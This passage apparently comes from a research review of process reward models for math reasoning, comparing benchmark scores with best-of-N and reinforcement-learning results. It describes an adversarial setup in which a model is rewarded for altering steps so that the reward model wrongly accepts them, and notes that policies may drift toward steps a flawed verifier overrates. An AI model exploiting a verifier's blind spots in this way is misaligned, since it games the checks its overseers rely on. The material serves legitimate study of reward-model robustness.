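The threshold for a single PRM can also change whether PRMScore and best-of-8 seem to agree. PRMScore depends on verdicts, which depend on each PRM's threshold, while best-of-8 uses the scores themselves. Skywork-PRM-7B chose more right answers in best-of-8 than any other PRM. With its PRMScore of 65.1, Somers' D for the 13 PRMs is 0.28, but it would be 0.03 with the 36.2 that Song and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model. For the seven PRMs, the same substitution would change Somers' D from −0.05 to −0.52.

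Math-Shepherd has almost as much influence on Somers' D. It has the lowest PRMScore of the 13 models but the third-best selection results. Without it, Somers' D for the other 12 would be 0.45, about two standard errors from zero. Excluding a model after seeing the results proves nothing, but there are two reasons Math-Shepherd might not fit the pattern. It learned to predict success, which selection requires, and its PRMScore is low partly because its threshold rejects half of all steps.

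### Two explanations for a weak relation

If more data confirmed a weak relation, one explanation would be that the step labels don't capture the errors that matter. PRMBench gives redundant steps as much weight as several kinds of false statement, but a redundant step does little harm if the goal is a correct answer. A PRM could lose many points on PRMBench for faults that have no effect on its selections. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that accuracy scores in general may not match a reward model's performance in best-of-N selection, search or reinforcement learning, and they recommend testing each model for its intended use.

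The other explanation is that best-of-N is a poor test of a PRM. It counts a selection as correct if the final answer is right, even when the steps contain errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that this inflates the scores of PRMs that tolerate flawed reasoning when the policy often reaches right answers by wrong steps. A PRM that rejects such a solution in favour of a sound one gains nothing, because both answers are right. If the alternative has a wrong answer, rejecting the flawed solution lowers the PRM's score even though it judged the steps correctly.

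The second explanation is more convincing for the false steps in ProcessBench, since anyone who wants sound reasoning should want a PRM to reject them. It is less convincing for PRMBench's redundancy labels, because users may accept redundant steps that the benchmark labels as errors. The best-of-8 results don't strongly support either explanation, because the thresholds and the small range of scores could produce a weak relation on their own.

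Comparing PRMs that differ in only one way is more informative than ranking unrelated PRMs. For example, as Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for their rollout labels, their PRMs got worse both on ProcessBench and at selecting answers. At least in that experiment, PRMs that judged steps better also selected answers better.

Which PRM selects better solutions also depends on the problems. Cheng and colleagues had their PRM and an earlier one each choose from the same 1,024 solutions per problem. Theirs did better on MATH (62.6% compared with 58.1%) but worse on GSM8K (91.6% compared with 93.0%). A step-level benchmark that ranked one PRM above the other could therefore agree with only one of these results.

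### Reinforcement learning with two PRMs

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) provide one of the more direct comparisons in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, because they trained the same policy with two PRMs. One came from ReST-MCTS, an earlier method that generates step labels through tree search. The other, APRM, learned from a second model trained to deceive it.

The second model takes a correct step from a MATH solution and changes it. Its reward is +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the new step is wrong and the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the new step is still correct. The PRM's reward is +1 for judging a step correctly and −1 for judging it incorrectly. Training alternates between the two models, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's training steps are unchanged correct ones. The wrong steps come from both current and earlier versions of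 the second model, so that the PRM keeps catching the kinds of error it saw earlier.

The deceiving model resembles a policy in reinforcement learning, since both search for steps that the PRM overrates. But the deceiving model is rewarded only for errors, while a policy might find them by accident. A program labels each changed step as right or wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it might reject a valid step that uses a different method.

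Juneja and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, on MATH with each reward. They also used the two PRMs to guide the untrained model as it wrote, with up to five attempts per step.

| Use of the reward | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Guidance, ReST-MCTS | 81.4% | 50.7% | 40.3% |
| Guidance, APRM | 80.0% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
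| Training, final answers only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Training, ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Training, APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

(JEEBench consists of problems from an Indian entrance examination. The researchers also report results for AIME 2025 and AMC, but the column headings seem to be swapped. The base model's 23.3% under AMC is 7 of 30, and AIME 2025 is the set with 30 problems.)

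Both PRMs gave better training results than the final-answer reward, which is further evidence that step rewards can help. APRM was the better of the two for training and also agreed more with the human labels in a sample of PRM800K. But with only two PRMs, the two rankings would match half the time by chance. The PRMs were also trained differently, so qualities other than agreement with annotators might explain the result.

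On MATH, ReST-MCTS was 1.4 points better than APRM at guiding the model, but APRM was 3.8 points better at training it. The first difference is too small to be sure of, but such a reversal has a plausible explanation. A PRM that guides a fixed model needs to rank the steps that the model already writes. In training, the PRM also has to stay accurate as the model shifts towards the steps it rates highly, and APRM was trained against a model that behaved similarly.

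The errors that APRM still missed involve using a real theorem without checking its conditions. One solution applied the alternating series test, which proves that certain sums converge, to a series whose terms don't alternate. Another applied Jensen's inequality to a function outside the region where the inequality holds. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the deceiving model was too weak to produce many errors of this kind. Missing conditions were also among the hardest errors for PRMs to detect in PRMBench. A policy trained with a PRM that misses these errors might learn to cite theorems carelessly, although the experiment didn't test for this.

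Another published case shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. A solution cancels a common factor in an expression whose numerator and denominator both approach zero as x approaches 1, and reaches the expected answer. ReST-MCTS accepted the step, while APRM flagged it. Juneja and colleagues treat the cancellation as a division by zero, which would be right if the problem asked for the value at x = 1. If it asked for the limit, the cancellation would be valid and APRM's flag would be a false alarm.

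Cheng and colleagues used one PRM and varied the rule for assigning credit, whereas Juneja and colleagues compared two PRMs under the same training algorithm. To test whether a benchmark predicts success in training, researchers would have to train copies of one policy with many PRMs, keeping the algorithm, problems and number of updates the same. With eight PRMs, Somers' D between benchmark scores and accuracy gains would have to be about 0.57 or higher to differ clearly from zero.

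Such a study would be more useful if annotators also labelled samples of each policy's solutions from before and after training. The false steps that became more common would be those the PRM had rewarded by mistake. Researchers could then check how many of these steps are of a type found in the benchmark, and whether PRMs that did better on that type had prevented the increase.
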